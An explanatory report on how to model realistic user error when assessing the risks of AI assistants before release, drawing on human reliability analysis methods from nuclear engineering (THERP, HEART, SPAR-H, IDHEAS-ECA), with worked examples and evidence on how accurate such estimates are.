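# Modelling realistic user error in pre-deployment risk assessment of AI assistants

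## What counts as user error, and why do tests of the assistant alone miss it?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. Before releasing a new one, a company usually runs a pre-deployment risk assessment, in which it tests the assistant and judges what harm it might cause and how likely that harm is. Most of the tests examine the assistant by itself. A tester or another program sends it a question and grades the reply.

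Whether a reply helps or harms also depends on the person who asked for it, who has to explain the problem, read the answer, decide whether to believe it and act on it. People make mistakes at every step. User error is an action or omission by a user that makes the outcome worse than the assistant and the situation allowed, regardless of cause or blame. Nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of comparable errors by plant operators for decades, using a family of methods called human reliability analysis (HRA), but no equivalent is standard for AI assistants.

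### One consultation in six steps

A man with a sore knee, for example, asks an assistant which painkiller to buy. He takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and adding ibuprofen would raise his risk of serious bleeding. His consultation has six steps.

1. He describes the problem. The usual error is an omitted detail: he mentions the knee and leaves out the warfarin.
2. The assistant answers. It suggests ibuprofen and adds, near the end, that people on blood thinners should avoid it. A false statement here would be the assistant's error and not the user's.
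3. He reads the answer. He may misread it, or stop at the name of the drug.
4. He believes or doubts it. If the assistant had wrongly called ibuprofen safe with warfarin, accepting that would be over-reliance. Dismissing the correct warning as legal boilerplate is under-reliance.
5. He acts. Even if he has understood the warning he can take the wrong action, for instance by buying a cold remedy that happens to contain ibuprofen.
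6. He notices that something is wrong, or fails to. Unusual bruising might send him to a pharmacist in time, which engineers call recovery. If he blames the bruises on the knee, there is no recovery.

A grader who saw only the reply would probably pass it because it names a common painkiller and includes the right warning, but the man can still end up in hospital.

The sequence is similar to one that medical device regulators already use. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a loop in which the user perceives information from a device, interprets it, decides, acts on the device and gets feedback. Assistants add a difficulty at the start of the loop. Users write the input in free text, so the answer depends on what they thought worth mentioning. In the Oxford medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues,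 *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, participants often gave incomplete or wrong information, according to Nature Asia (2026).

### Slips, mistakes and violations

The steps show where an error occurs but not why. To explain errors, safety engineers mostly borrow from the psychologist James Reason, who sorted them by what the person intended. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason first asks whether the person intended to act at all, since an involuntary movement does not count as an error. He then asks whether the intended actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip (doing the wrong thing, such as writing 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 on a prescription) or a lapse (forgetting to do something). If they went as planned but still missed the goal, the plan was inadequate and the error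 is a mistake, as when a junior doctor prescribes too much because they do not know that kidney disease calls for a lower dose.

Violations differ from both because the person knowingly breaks a rule. In its guidance on human failure, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes them as usually well-meaning and rarely malicious. Most come from a wish to get the job done.

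All of these occur with assistants. A parent asking about a child's dose makes a slip by typing 52 kilograms for a child who weighs 25. The man with the sore knee has a lapse if he means to mention his warfarin but forgets while describing the pain. If he leaves it out because he supposes the assistant can see his pharmacy records, he makes a mistake. An office worker commits a violation by skipping the employer's required check of an assistant's figures against the original documents when the deadline is ten minutes away.

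The two versions of the warfarin omission look identical in a chat log, but they need different remedies. According to HSE, slips and lapses happen in familiar tasks that people perform without concentrating, so training cannot eliminate them, but better design makes them rarer. Training and good procedures reduce mistakes. To reduce violations, an employer has to find out why people break the rule, since the rule itself may be unworkable. A company with millions of anonymous customers can train hardly any of them, so it has to rely mostly on the design of the assistant. An assistant that asks about other medicines would catch the lapse and probably the mistake too.

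HSE acknowledges that the categories are hard to separate in practice, and the violation category fits public AI assistants less well than workplaces. Someone has to know a rule to violate it. Many users of a public assistant have never read its usage policy, so what looks like a violation may be a mistake. HSE describes the same problem among workers who were never trained in the correct procedure.

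### Misuse without malice

Misuse is inadvertent when someone uses an assistant for something it isn't fit for without intending harm, and malicious when they do intend harm. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction and divide unintended harm by whether it falls on the user or on someone else. Their example of deliberate misuse is a user planning a biological attack. A user who relies on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support, and so delays seeing a professional, harms only themselves. A manager who trusts a model's biased output and makes a discriminatory hiring decision unintentionally harms someone else.

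Driver-assistance software shows how much damage unintended user error can do. Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount that the US road safety regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" played an apparent role. The regulator also found that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla's president missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls during a 2016 test of the system. Kahn and colleagues treat such cases as automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. A person may follow a wrong instruction from the aid (an error of commission) or fail to act because the aid raised no alarm (an error of omission).

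The FDA asks medical device manufacturers to evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse, including use by people for whom they never intended the device. It excludes "abnormal use", meaning reckless or rule-breaking acts and sabotage that no reasonable interface design could prevent. Under the same test, the risk assessment of an empathetic chatbot would include lonely users who treat it as a therapist, even if the terms of service tell them not to.

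### Which steps the usual tests reach

Developers rely on four main kinds of test. The first, a question benchmark, is a fixed set of questions with known answers. It measures only the assistant's answer, because a researcher who knows which facts matter wrote the question. A benchmark question about knee pain and warfarin would mention the warfarin.

In red-teaming, testers or other models play attackers and try to get harmful output from the assistant. They write their own messages, but as adversaries they have no reason to forget a relevant detail or misunderstand a warning.

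In a simulated conversation, a language model plays the user over several turns. The model can leave things out and react to the answer, so the test imitates some of the human steps. But the simulated user may not leave out the same things real people do, and it does not act on the advice, for example by taking tablets.

An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with an assistant than people without one. Real participants describe the problem, read and judge the assistant's answers, and act on them, so the study can include the whole consultation, but only for the participants and task the researchers chose.

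| Test | Describe | Answer | Read | Believe or doubt | Act | Notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Red-teaming | As an attacker | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Simulated conversation | Imitated | Yes | Imitated | Imitated | Rarely | Rarely |
| Uplift study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within the set task | If the study allows it |

Companies publish results of this sort in "system cards", the test reports that accompany a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 has sections on single harmful requests, single benign requests, multi-turn testing, self-harm and eating disorders, along with a question-answering benchmark for bias. An earlier Anthropic card includes a virology uplift trial, prompted by concern about biological weapons. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful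 requests and low rates of refusing benign ones. These rates describe the assistant's behaviour, so a reader cannot work out from them how often an ordinary user, asking in good faith, ends up worse off.

### The case for testing interactions

Ibrahim and colleagues trace the gap to three weaknesses in current evaluation, one of which is that most tests cover only a single exchange. Some harmful behaviour is compositional, meaning that the pattern across fifty replies can be harmful even though each reply is innocuous. Some is emergent, appearing only after several turns. They cite work showing that models express selfhood and emotion disproportionately later in a conversation, which a one-question test never reaches.

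Tests also assume one universal user. Real users differ in expertise, vocabulary and state of mind, and these differences affect how models respond. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models refuse dangerous requests at different rates depending on who seems to be asking, and that they respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English.

Their remaining complaint, about validity, bears most directly on user error. Tests measure what a model produces, not how the product affects people. A grader can detect manipulative language in a reply, but finding out whether it changed the user's decision requires collecting data on the user.

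They propose interactive evaluation, which follows an exchange over many turns, measures its effect on the user, or does both. Whether a test is interactive does not depend on whether humans take part, since a simulated user can adapt to the replies and a human panel can grade single replies in a static test. The designer of an interactive test starts from what users want and how they work with the model, which ranges from delegating a whole task to idle conversation. The designer then specifies how a given behaviour of the model might affect people's beliefs, their actions or the quality of the finished work, decides how to measure that effect, and chooses a form of human participation. Chat logs are authentic, but they are hard to obtain and provide weak evidence of cause. Controlled studies can establish cause, but they are expensive and their conditions are artificial. Simulations avoid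 exposing people to harm but tend to understate how much real users vary, especially those in marginalised groups. Once an experiment has linked a model behaviour to a human outcome, a cheap static test for that behaviour can stand in for the experiment.

This is an argument for a research programme and reports no new experiment. It also concentrates on harms that build up over weeks, such as emotional dependence, whereas the consultation about the sore knee takes three minutes. Its criticism of single-exchange tests is also somewhat weaker now that system cards include multi-turn tests. But those tests still grade only text, and the gap between what an assistant writes and how it affects the user is as wide in a short consultation as in a long one.

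*Safe for Whom?* (2025) partly addresses this by giving graders the user's circumstances. They score how likely the reply is to harm that particular person, from 1 to 7, and score severity separately. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt gets a 7 for likelihood, and generic advice that ignores the user's constraints gets a 4. This would catch a reply that recommends ibuprofen to a man the grader knows is on warfarin, but the grader would still have to guess what he will do with the recommendation.

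### Errors as probabilities

HRA replaces that guess with an estimate. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error in a defined task under defined conditions. An event tree divides each step of the task into success and failure branches and assigns a probability to each. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the probabilities of human error and equipment failure to estimate how likely the harmful outcomes are.

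In a hypothetical group of 100 warfarin patients, if 20 don't mention taking the drug, the human error probability (HEP) for that step is 0.2. If 10 of those 20 then skim past the warning and take ibuprofen, 10 of the 100 patients are put at risk. An analyst who measured skimming among all users and found a rate of 0.25 would multiply 0.2 by 0.25 and get 5 in 100. That is half the true figure, because people in a hurry are more likely both to omit details and to skim. Engineers call this link between failures "dependence".

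Regulators differ on how far to trust such figures. The FDA considers the probability of use errors very difficult to determine, and notes that many are found only when someone simulates and observes the use of a device. It therefore tells manufacturers to base their decisions on the severity of the possible harm. HSE accepts quantification but warns against precise and suspiciously low probabilities given without the assumptions or data behind them.

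### Does the term blame the user?

Many people who study accidents dislike the phrase "human error", and with reason. The cognitive scientist Don Norman was called in to examine nuclear and aviation accidents and concluded that bad design had caused them. He says in Typotheque's *Don Norman, Usablity Expert* that if the designers had set out to cause human error, "they could not have done better." *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this concern to AI using Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. When a medical chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient must not take, the nurse whose job was to catch the mistake is blamed for it.

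People were blamed for system failures long before chatbots. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because those in charge found mass theft easier to believe than a software fault. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, explains that blaming individuals is appealing because it is emotionally satisfying, suits managers, and is legally convenient.

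Reason proposed to keep studying errors but stop assuming that they reveal something about the character of the person who makes them. *To Err Is Human*, from the National Academies Press, likewise states that attributing an accident to human error "is not the same as assigning blame." The evidence favours this view. Investigators judged some 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance blameless. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* records that a small number of signals on British railways accounted for a very large share of the cases in which trains passed a red signal, which suggests that those signals were hard to see rather than that certain drivers were careless. If the same situation leads different people into error, the error rate depends on the situation at least as much as on the people in it. An HEP reflects this because it describes a person, a task and an interface together.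 Moving the warfarin warning to the top of the answer should make the same users less likely to miss it. In the nurse's case, an event tree gives the chatbot's bad recommendation its own branch, before the nurse's chance to catch it.

The objection is partly right. A developer that measured a high rate of omitted details could publish the figure as proof that its assistant was sound and its customers were careless, and a rate from a single interface would not rule this out. A developer could also randomly assign users to two versions of the assistant, only one of which asks about other medicines. If users omitted far fewer details with that version, carelessness could not explain the difference.

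## How do engineers put a number on human error?

Engineers have devised more than 40 methods of human reliability analysis, and most follow the same basic steps. An analyst breaks a job into tasks, gives each task a starting probability of error, and adjusts that probability for working conditions. The results go into the probabilistic risk assessment of the whole plant, alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves.

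In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Kelly and Boring (2009) put ordinary human performance at one error in every 100 to 1,000 attempts. Exceptionally good performance can lower the rate to one in 10,000 or even 100,000, while in poor conditions people fail at least one time in ten. Hardware usually fails much less often, and Kelly and Boring call it unrealistic to set the human figures lower to satisfy a regulator.

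The four methods below date from 1983 to 2022. They differ mainly in where the starting probability comes from and how the analyst combines the conditions.

### THERP: small steps and an event tree

Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, developed the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP). Swain and H. E. Guttmann completed its manual, the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, in 1983. Its error rates come from reactor control rooms, bomb-building, chemical processing and expert estimates.

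For each small action, such as reading a dial or closing a valve, a THERP analyst finds the closest match in the handbook's tables and takes its nominal HEP. The tables also give an error factor, which expresses the uncertainty. A median of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 means a range from 0.0002 to 0.005. The analyst then multiplies the nominal value by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the person's experience. After adjusting for dependence between actions, the analyst puts them on an event tree and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure.

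In an example from Kelly and Boring, a crew has to isolate a reactor's coolant system from a neighbouring cooling system. The crew must restore signal power, restore power to the control circuits, and then close at least one of two valves. The HEP is 0.01 for each of the first three actions and 0.5 for the second valve. Three paths lead to failure:

- The crew fails to restore signal power: 0.01.
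- It restores signal power but not control power: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.
- It restores both but leaves both valves open: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0049.

The total is 0.0248. Kelly and Boring skip the factors of 0.99, which hardly matter when errors are rare, and get 0.025.

The tree can also show recovery as a dashed line from a failure back to the success path. If a supervisor caught half of the failures to restore signal power, the total would drop to about 0.02.

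### When one failure makes the next more likely

The second valve is presumably about as easy to close as the first, but its failure probability is 0.5 rather than 0.01 because the crew reaches it only after failing at the first, and whatever went wrong there may well go wrong again. Together, the two figures mean that the crew leaves both valves open once in 200 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 if the failures were independent.

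THERP has five levels of dependence between errors, each with a formula for the probability of the second error once the first has happened. In these formulas, N is the probability of the second error on its own.

| Level of dependence | Formula | Result if N = 0.1 | Result if N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
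| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For an N of 0.01, high dependence gives 0.505, almost exactly the figure for the second valve.

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the five formulas are versions of one. Each is a weighted average of 1 and N, a + (1 − a)N, where the degree of dependence a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. For rare errors, the choice of dependence level therefore matters far more than N does. If N is 0.001, moving from zero to low dependence makes the second error 51 times as likely.

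Analysts rely heavily on these values, even though they have no documented basis. According to Yang and Park, the handbook itself recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts still use the original values four decades later. Yang and Park have begun to estimate them from experiments in which students raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. For one pair of steps, five of 15 students failed the earlier step, and one of those five also failed the later one, giving a conditional probability of 0.2. Taking 0.001 as the basic probability, they calculate a degree of dependence of (0.2 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001), or about 0.20. Across the eight pairs they list, the degree of dependence ranges from about 0.20 to 1.

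These estimates are preliminary and probably too high. For one of the pairs with complete dependence, the finding rests on a single student who failed both steps. Yang and Park borrowed the basic probability of 0.001 from another method, SPAR-H, because they could not measure a rate free of dependence. The students failed the earlier steps in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time, so 0.001 looks low for them. Using 0.1 instead would cut the estimate of 0.20 to 0.11.

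To choose a level of dependence, a THERP analyst considers how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. Kelly and Boring add that stress creates dependence when it changes how people work, for instance when anxious operators start leaving decisions to the shift supervisor. If stress only makes every error more likely, it belongs in the multipliers instead.

This assumes the analyst knows how stressed the people are. The average skimming rate was 0.25 across the warfarin patients, but 0.5 among those who had left out the drug. An analyst who could not tell which patients were in a hurry would need a degree of dependence of one third, between moderate and high, to account for the difference.

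### HEART: a generic task and its error-producing conditions

THERP takes a lot of work, because the analyst has to model every small step. J. C. Williams published a much quicker method in 1986, the human error assessment and reduction technique (HEART), which is still common in Britain. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, describe how it works. The analyst matches the whole task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal HEP, and then goes through a list of 38 error-producing conditions, such as unfamiliarity or shortage of time. Every condition has a maximum effect, from 1.02 to 17, by which it could multiply the probability of error. The analyst judges what proportion of that maximum applies:

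HEP = generic HEP × [(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1] × the same bracket for each further condition

Subtracting 1 and adding it back makes the bracket equal 1 when the proportion is zero, so an absent condition changes nothing.

In a common teaching example, an inexperienced plant operator has to isolate a bypass line. The generic task is restoring a system to a new state by following procedures, which has a nominal HEP of 0.003, and five conditions apply. The last column of the table shows the result if a second analyst agrees about the conditions but judges every proportion to be half as large.

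| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion | Multiplier | Multiplier with half the proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Technique opposite to the usual one | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Misjudged risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| All five multiplied | | | 90.5 | 18.3 |
| **HEP** | | | **0.27** | **0.055** |

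The two analysts differ by a factor of five, and nothing in the method settles who is right.

Sources differ on what the proportion means. Baweja and colleagues treat it as the chance that the condition is present, while other descriptions treat it as how strongly the condition applies. The arithmetic is the same either way. A condition with a maximum effect of 17 multiplies the HEP by 5.8 on average if it has a 30% chance of being present, and by 5.8 if it applies at 30% strength.

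HEART is perhaps most useful for reducing error, since its multipliers show which remedy is worth paying for. Changing the technique to match what operators were used to would cut the HEP in the example from 0.27 to 0.045, while restoring morale would only cut it to 0.24. This ranking is also more robust than the HEP itself, because the second analyst, who assumed proportions half as large, would put the same remedy first.

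HEART covers some nuclear tasks poorly, so a later team adapted it as the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), with newer data and task types specific to nuclear plants. NARA combines the conditions the same way HEART does.

### SPAR-H: two starting values and eight factors

The NRC needed a simple method for routine work, such as judging how serious a plant incident had been. The current version of its Standardized Plant Analysis Risk HRA method (SPAR-H) dates from 2005. It has only two starting values, both calibrated against older methods including THERP. The nominal HEP is 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening or what to do) and 0.001 for action (carrying it out).

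The analyst multiplies the starting value by a number from a worksheet for each of eight performance influencing factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. High stress doubles the HEP, extreme stress multiplies it by 5, and a missing or misleading display multiplies it by 50. Unlike the conditions in HEART, these factors can also lower the HEP, and ample time can cut it to a hundredth of its starting value. If there isn't enough time to do the task, the analyst sets the HEP to 1 regardless of the other factors.

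Kelly and Boring calculate the human error probability (HEP) for a crew trying to restore a plant's service water. They assume the diagnosis is simple and leave it out. The base probability of error is 0.001, which they multiply by 10 because the crew has barely enough time, by 2 for high stress and by 5 for a highly complex task. The HEP is therefore 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 0.1.

If the same three factors applied to a diagnosis, the product would be 0.01 × 100 = 1, or certain failure. Poor procedures (another 5) would raise it to 5, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for this, which analysts use when three or more factors are unfavourable. With P for the starting value and F for the product of all the factors, it is:

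HEP = P × F / [P × (F − 1) + 1]

The corrected HEPs for the diagnosis are 0.50 with three unfavourable factors and 0.83 with four. The correction multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the HEP never exceeds 1, however large the odds become. It makes little difference to small HEPs, and would lower the service water figure only from 0.1 to 0.09.

The analyst assigns a level of dependence between two actions, as in THERP, based on whether the same crew performs both, whether they are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew gets new cues in between.

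### IDHEAS-ECA: five ways for thinking to fail

By the 2000s the NRC was using several methods, and in 2006 its commissioners asked for a single one, or at least for guidance on when to use each. The agency also wanted to analyse work that older methods covered badly, such as setting up portable equipment outside the control room in an emergency. It developed IDHEAS-ECA and published the manual, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, in 2022.

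Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *The NRC’s New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, explain that the method divides any task into five cognitive functions:

- detection, or noticing cues and gathering information
- understanding, or making sense of the situation
- decisionmaking, or choosing and planning a response
- action, or carrying out the plan
- coordination between teams

A task may need only some of these functions. The analyst estimates a separate human error probability (HEP) for each one it needs, because different conditions impair different functions. A poorly lit gauge, for example, mainly affects detection.

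The conditions come from a list of 20 performance influencing factors, which describe the surroundings, the equipment, the people and the task. Three of them set the base HEP: how available and reliable the information is, how familiar the scenario is, and how complex the task is. If more than one is unfavourable, the analyst combines their probabilities as the chance that at least one causes a failure. Each of the other 17 has a weight, and the weights add:

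HEP for one function = base HEP × [1 + (weight 1 − 1) + (weight 2 − 1) + …] / recovery factor

The recovery factor is 1 unless the people involved have a real chance to notice and correct the error. The full formula also has a term for interactions between factors, which analysts leave at 1 unless they have data supporting another value.

A weight is the error rate with an unfavourable condition divided by the error rate without it. Suppose that in an experiment people misunderstood 4% of situations when they had a clear procedure and 20% when the procedure was ambiguous. The weight of an ambiguous procedure for errors of understanding would be 20 / 4 = 5. Real evidence is seldom this neat, so Xing and colleagues trusted data from nuclear plants most, adjusted them using other studies, and filled gaps by interpolation and engineering judgement.

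Ratios also can't be applied safely to every base HEP. The weight of 5 is plausible for a task that people get wrong 4% of the time, but it produces an impossible probability of 1.5 for a task they get wrong 30% of the time. The formula has no correction for this like the one in SPAR-H.

For example, a crew that has to work out what is wrong with a plant from moderately incomplete information has a base HEP of 0.05. If the procedure is also ambiguous (weight 5) and the system does not show its state clearly (weight 2), the HEP for understanding rises to 0.05 × (1 + 4 + 1) = 0.30.

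The analyst then combines this probability with those of the other functions. If the HEP for detection is 0.01, the chance that at least one of the two fails is 1 − (0.70 × 0.99) = 0.307. If the crew also has a 0.05 probability of running out of time despite doing everything right, the overall HEP is 1 − (0.693 × 0.95) = 0.34. Time pressure, which makes people hurry and make mistakes, is counted separately as one of the 17 weighted factors.

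The NRC has also changed how it handles dependence. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, tell the analyst to ask what the first failure changed for the people doing the next task. It may have left them with less time or a wrong idea of what is happening, or tied up equipment they now need. The analyst adds those conditions to the second task and recalculates its HEP. For a quick estimate, the analyst can instead combine the second task's original HEP with a fixed value for each way the first failure could affect it. With only one such effect, this is algebraically the same as THERP's formula, with the fixed value as the degree of dependence. The advantage of this approach is that the analyst has to name a cause, which suggests a remedy.

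Neither method accounts for cases where one error makes the next less likely. Kelly and Boring mention a failure that sets off an alarm, which makes people more careful with the next task. Leaving out such cases makes the estimates somewhat pessimistic, which is usually safer than making them optimistic.

### Should the conditions multiply or add?

| | THERP | HEART | SPAR-H | IDHEAS-ECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
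| Starting value | Table entry for each small action | One of 9 generic tasks | 0.01 for diagnosis, 0.001 for action | Three base factors, for each cognitive function |
| Conditions | Mainly stress, task type and experience | 38 error-producing conditions | 8 factors | 17 weighted factors |
| Combination | Multiply | Multiply | Multiply, with a correction | Add |
| Dependence between tasks | Five levels | Not in the formula | Five levels | Changed conditions for the later task |

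The rule for combining conditions, in the third row of the table, has a large effect on the results. Multiplying the weights of 5 and 2 in the last example would have given 0.50 instead of 0.30, and the gap widens with every further condition. In the HEART example, adding the five effects instead of multiplying them would lower the operator's HEP from 0.27 to 0.03.

The NRC commissioned Baweja and colleagues to find out whether either approach had a sound basis. They interviewed eight developers and researchers of HRA methods. None strongly defended multiplication, and they generally attributed it to historical convention. Published experiments give more support to addition. In studies that combined stressors such as heat and noise, the joint effect was generally about the sum of the separate effects and very rarely more.

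That favours IDHEAS-ECA only modestly, because many of the experiments varied just one or two conditions, whereas an analyst may have to combine five or six. All but one of the developers also believed that the factors influence one another. If they do, a simple sum may be wrong too, since a tired novice could make more errors than the separate effects of tiredness and inexperience add up to. IDHEAS-ECA also treats three base factors differently from the rest, which no other method reviewed by Baweja and colleagues does. They did not find support for this and recommend new experiments to test both choices.

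### What the analyst has to decide

The arithmetic in all four formulas is simple, but the decisions that come before it are difficult, beginning with how finely to divide the job. In SPAR-H, a job has a nominal HEP of 0.001 if it counts as one action, but a total of about 0.01 if it is divided into ten. The methods differ on this point. Kelly and Boring complain that analysts often misapply THERP by estimating a whole task without breaking it down. Xing and colleagues recommend starting with a single task and splitting it only where conditions differ between parts.

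The analyst also has to classify the task and judge how bad the conditions were. Kelly and Boring have their students practise this on an accident with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. A technician typed X, for X-ray mode, by mistake and corrected it to E, for electron mode. This unanticipated sequence of keystrokes made the machine deliver 25,000 rads instead of the intended 200. An error message then made it look as if no dose had been delivered, so the technician fired the beam twice more. The patient died four months later. The students have to estimate the probability that someone would enter and give the wrong dose.

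An analyst who treats this as an action with a poor display gets 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. One who calls the display misleading, which seems fair, gets 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. One who decides that the task was really a diagnosis of whether the patient had already received a dose gets 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. All three have followed the worksheet correctly. None of the figures includes the chance that the machine would turn a corrected keystroke into an overdose, which was a fault in the machine and needs its own branch in the event tree.

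Xing and colleagues warn that analysts who go straight to the software may overlook important conditions or count the same one twice, so that two people analysing the same event get different results. They want the analyst to write out the event's story, timeline and context before calculating anything. Both THERP and IDHEAS-ECA include a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices. For the Therac-25, that would mean reporting a range from 0.01 to 0.5 and explaining which decision about the task produced each end.

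## Where do human error rates come from, and how well do they predict?

The probabilities in these methods come from a fairly small set of observations, mostly of nuclear plant operators, and from expert judgement where data are missing. Researchers have tested the predictions several times against what people did. Analysts can usually tell hard tasks from easy ones, but their individual estimates are rough. In one of the more favourable tests, more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

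### Who was watched, and doing what

Many of THERP's error rates came from other industries. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, reports that researchers worked extensively in the 1980s to check that the rates held for nuclear plants. Other methods reused much of the same material, so two methods can agree simply because they draw on the same source. New data were slow to arrive, and in 1990 *Human Error Data Collection and Data Generation* described valid and usable figures as "remarkably elusive".

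*Human reliability data requirements* (Taylor-Adams and Kirwan, 1995) reviews 30 difficult years of collecting such data and outlines a new database at Birmingham University, which became CORE-DATA, the Computerized Operator Reliability and Error Database. Most of the entries that researchers later used to test HRA methods came from observing people at work in plants or in simulators, though at least one was based on expert judgement.

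The NRC found a cheaper source of data in the training that operators already do. Licensed crews regularly practise emergencies in a simulator and review each session with their trainer. A program called SACADA records how well the crew did. According to the NRC, plants take part voluntarily and get the software free. Chang and Franklin (2018) explain in *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* that SACADA is meant to improve training as well as to supply error probabilities.

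By March 2018, SACADA had recorded 26,153 performances of a step by a crew, of which 209 (0.8%) were unsatisfactory. This rate averages over very different steps, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. About 12 crews had attempted each step, and 93% of the 2,155 steps had no unsatisfactory performances. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with any failure rate up to about 22%. The NRC therefore groups the public data by conditions rather than by step, giving the number of trials and unsatisfactory performances for each combination of performance influencing factors.

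South Korea's atomic energy research institute runs a similar scheme, HuREX, but leaves less of the judging to the plants. Human reliability specialists search videos and logs of training sessions for unsafe acts, and colleagues review their classifications. Between January 2017 and June 2019 they collected 44,585 data points from licensed operators of the APR1400, a reactor with a digital control room. Every instruction in a procedure counts as an opportunity for error. The researchers use regression to estimate how much each condition raises or lowers the error probability.

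Measured error rates, like estimated ones, depend on how finely someone divides the job, so rates from different datasets are comparable only if they count opportunities for error in the same way.

The NRC's newest collection, IDHEAS-DATA, mostly gathers existing evidence and does not depend on a single group of people. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra's draft, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, combines nuclear operating records and simulator results with data from other industries, psychology experiments and expert judgement. It sorts the findings into 27 tables, of which 20 cover the performance influencing factors one at a time. The rest cover topics such as the lowest error rates on record, combinations of factors, dependence and recovery. Xing and colleagues say the NRC needed the collection because many older methods had no strong basis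 in data, and the uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

The NRC published the current edition, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January and a companion volume, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025), in July.

### Kirwan's test with known error rates

In the 1990s the British researcher Barry Kirwan tested three methods for estimating human error probabilities, using tasks whose error rates he already knew. According to *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008), he took 30 tasks from CORE-DATA and recruited 30 analysts with suitable experience. Ten used THERP, ten HEART, and ten JHEDI, a quick screening method from the British nuclear industry. The analysts had two days to make their estimates from written descriptions.

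On average, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. *Estimating the impact of label design*, which applies HEART to drug administration, gives the range as 60% to 87%. Bell and Holroyd's *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (2009) reports that none of the three methods outperformed the others.

A factor of ten is a generous margin, since any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as accurate if the recorded rate is 0.01. An analyst who answered 0.01 for every task would also have scored well, provided that most of the recorded rates lay in that range. The correlations are better evidence of skill, because identical answers would not have correlated with the recorded rates. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates had a statistically significant positive correlation with the recorded rates.

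The analysts were much worse at judging their own accuracy. Their self-assessments overlapped with their actual accuracy only 23% of the time, and they were as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. An analyst's confidence in a figure is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right.

Kirwan also chose tasks that suit these methods. The tasks resembled maintenance work, in which people apply practised skills or follow rules, and he left out tasks that require people to work out what is happening. Reading an assistant's advice about an unfamiliar illness is closer to the tasks he left out.

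### Why analysts disagree

An exercise run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, had already shown how hard it is to get analysts to agree. Fifteen teams took part at various stages, and the organisers removed sources of disagreement one by one.

At first each team analysed the same maintenance procedures in its own way, dividing up the work so differently that nobody could sensibly compare the results. The organisers then told the teams which two errors to analyse, but the estimates still varied widely. Finally they chose a single error, a failure to notice that a valve had not closed properly, and supplied every part of the analysis except the error's probability. The spread narrowed but remained considerable, because teams looked up the error in different THERP tables or picked different rows of the same table.

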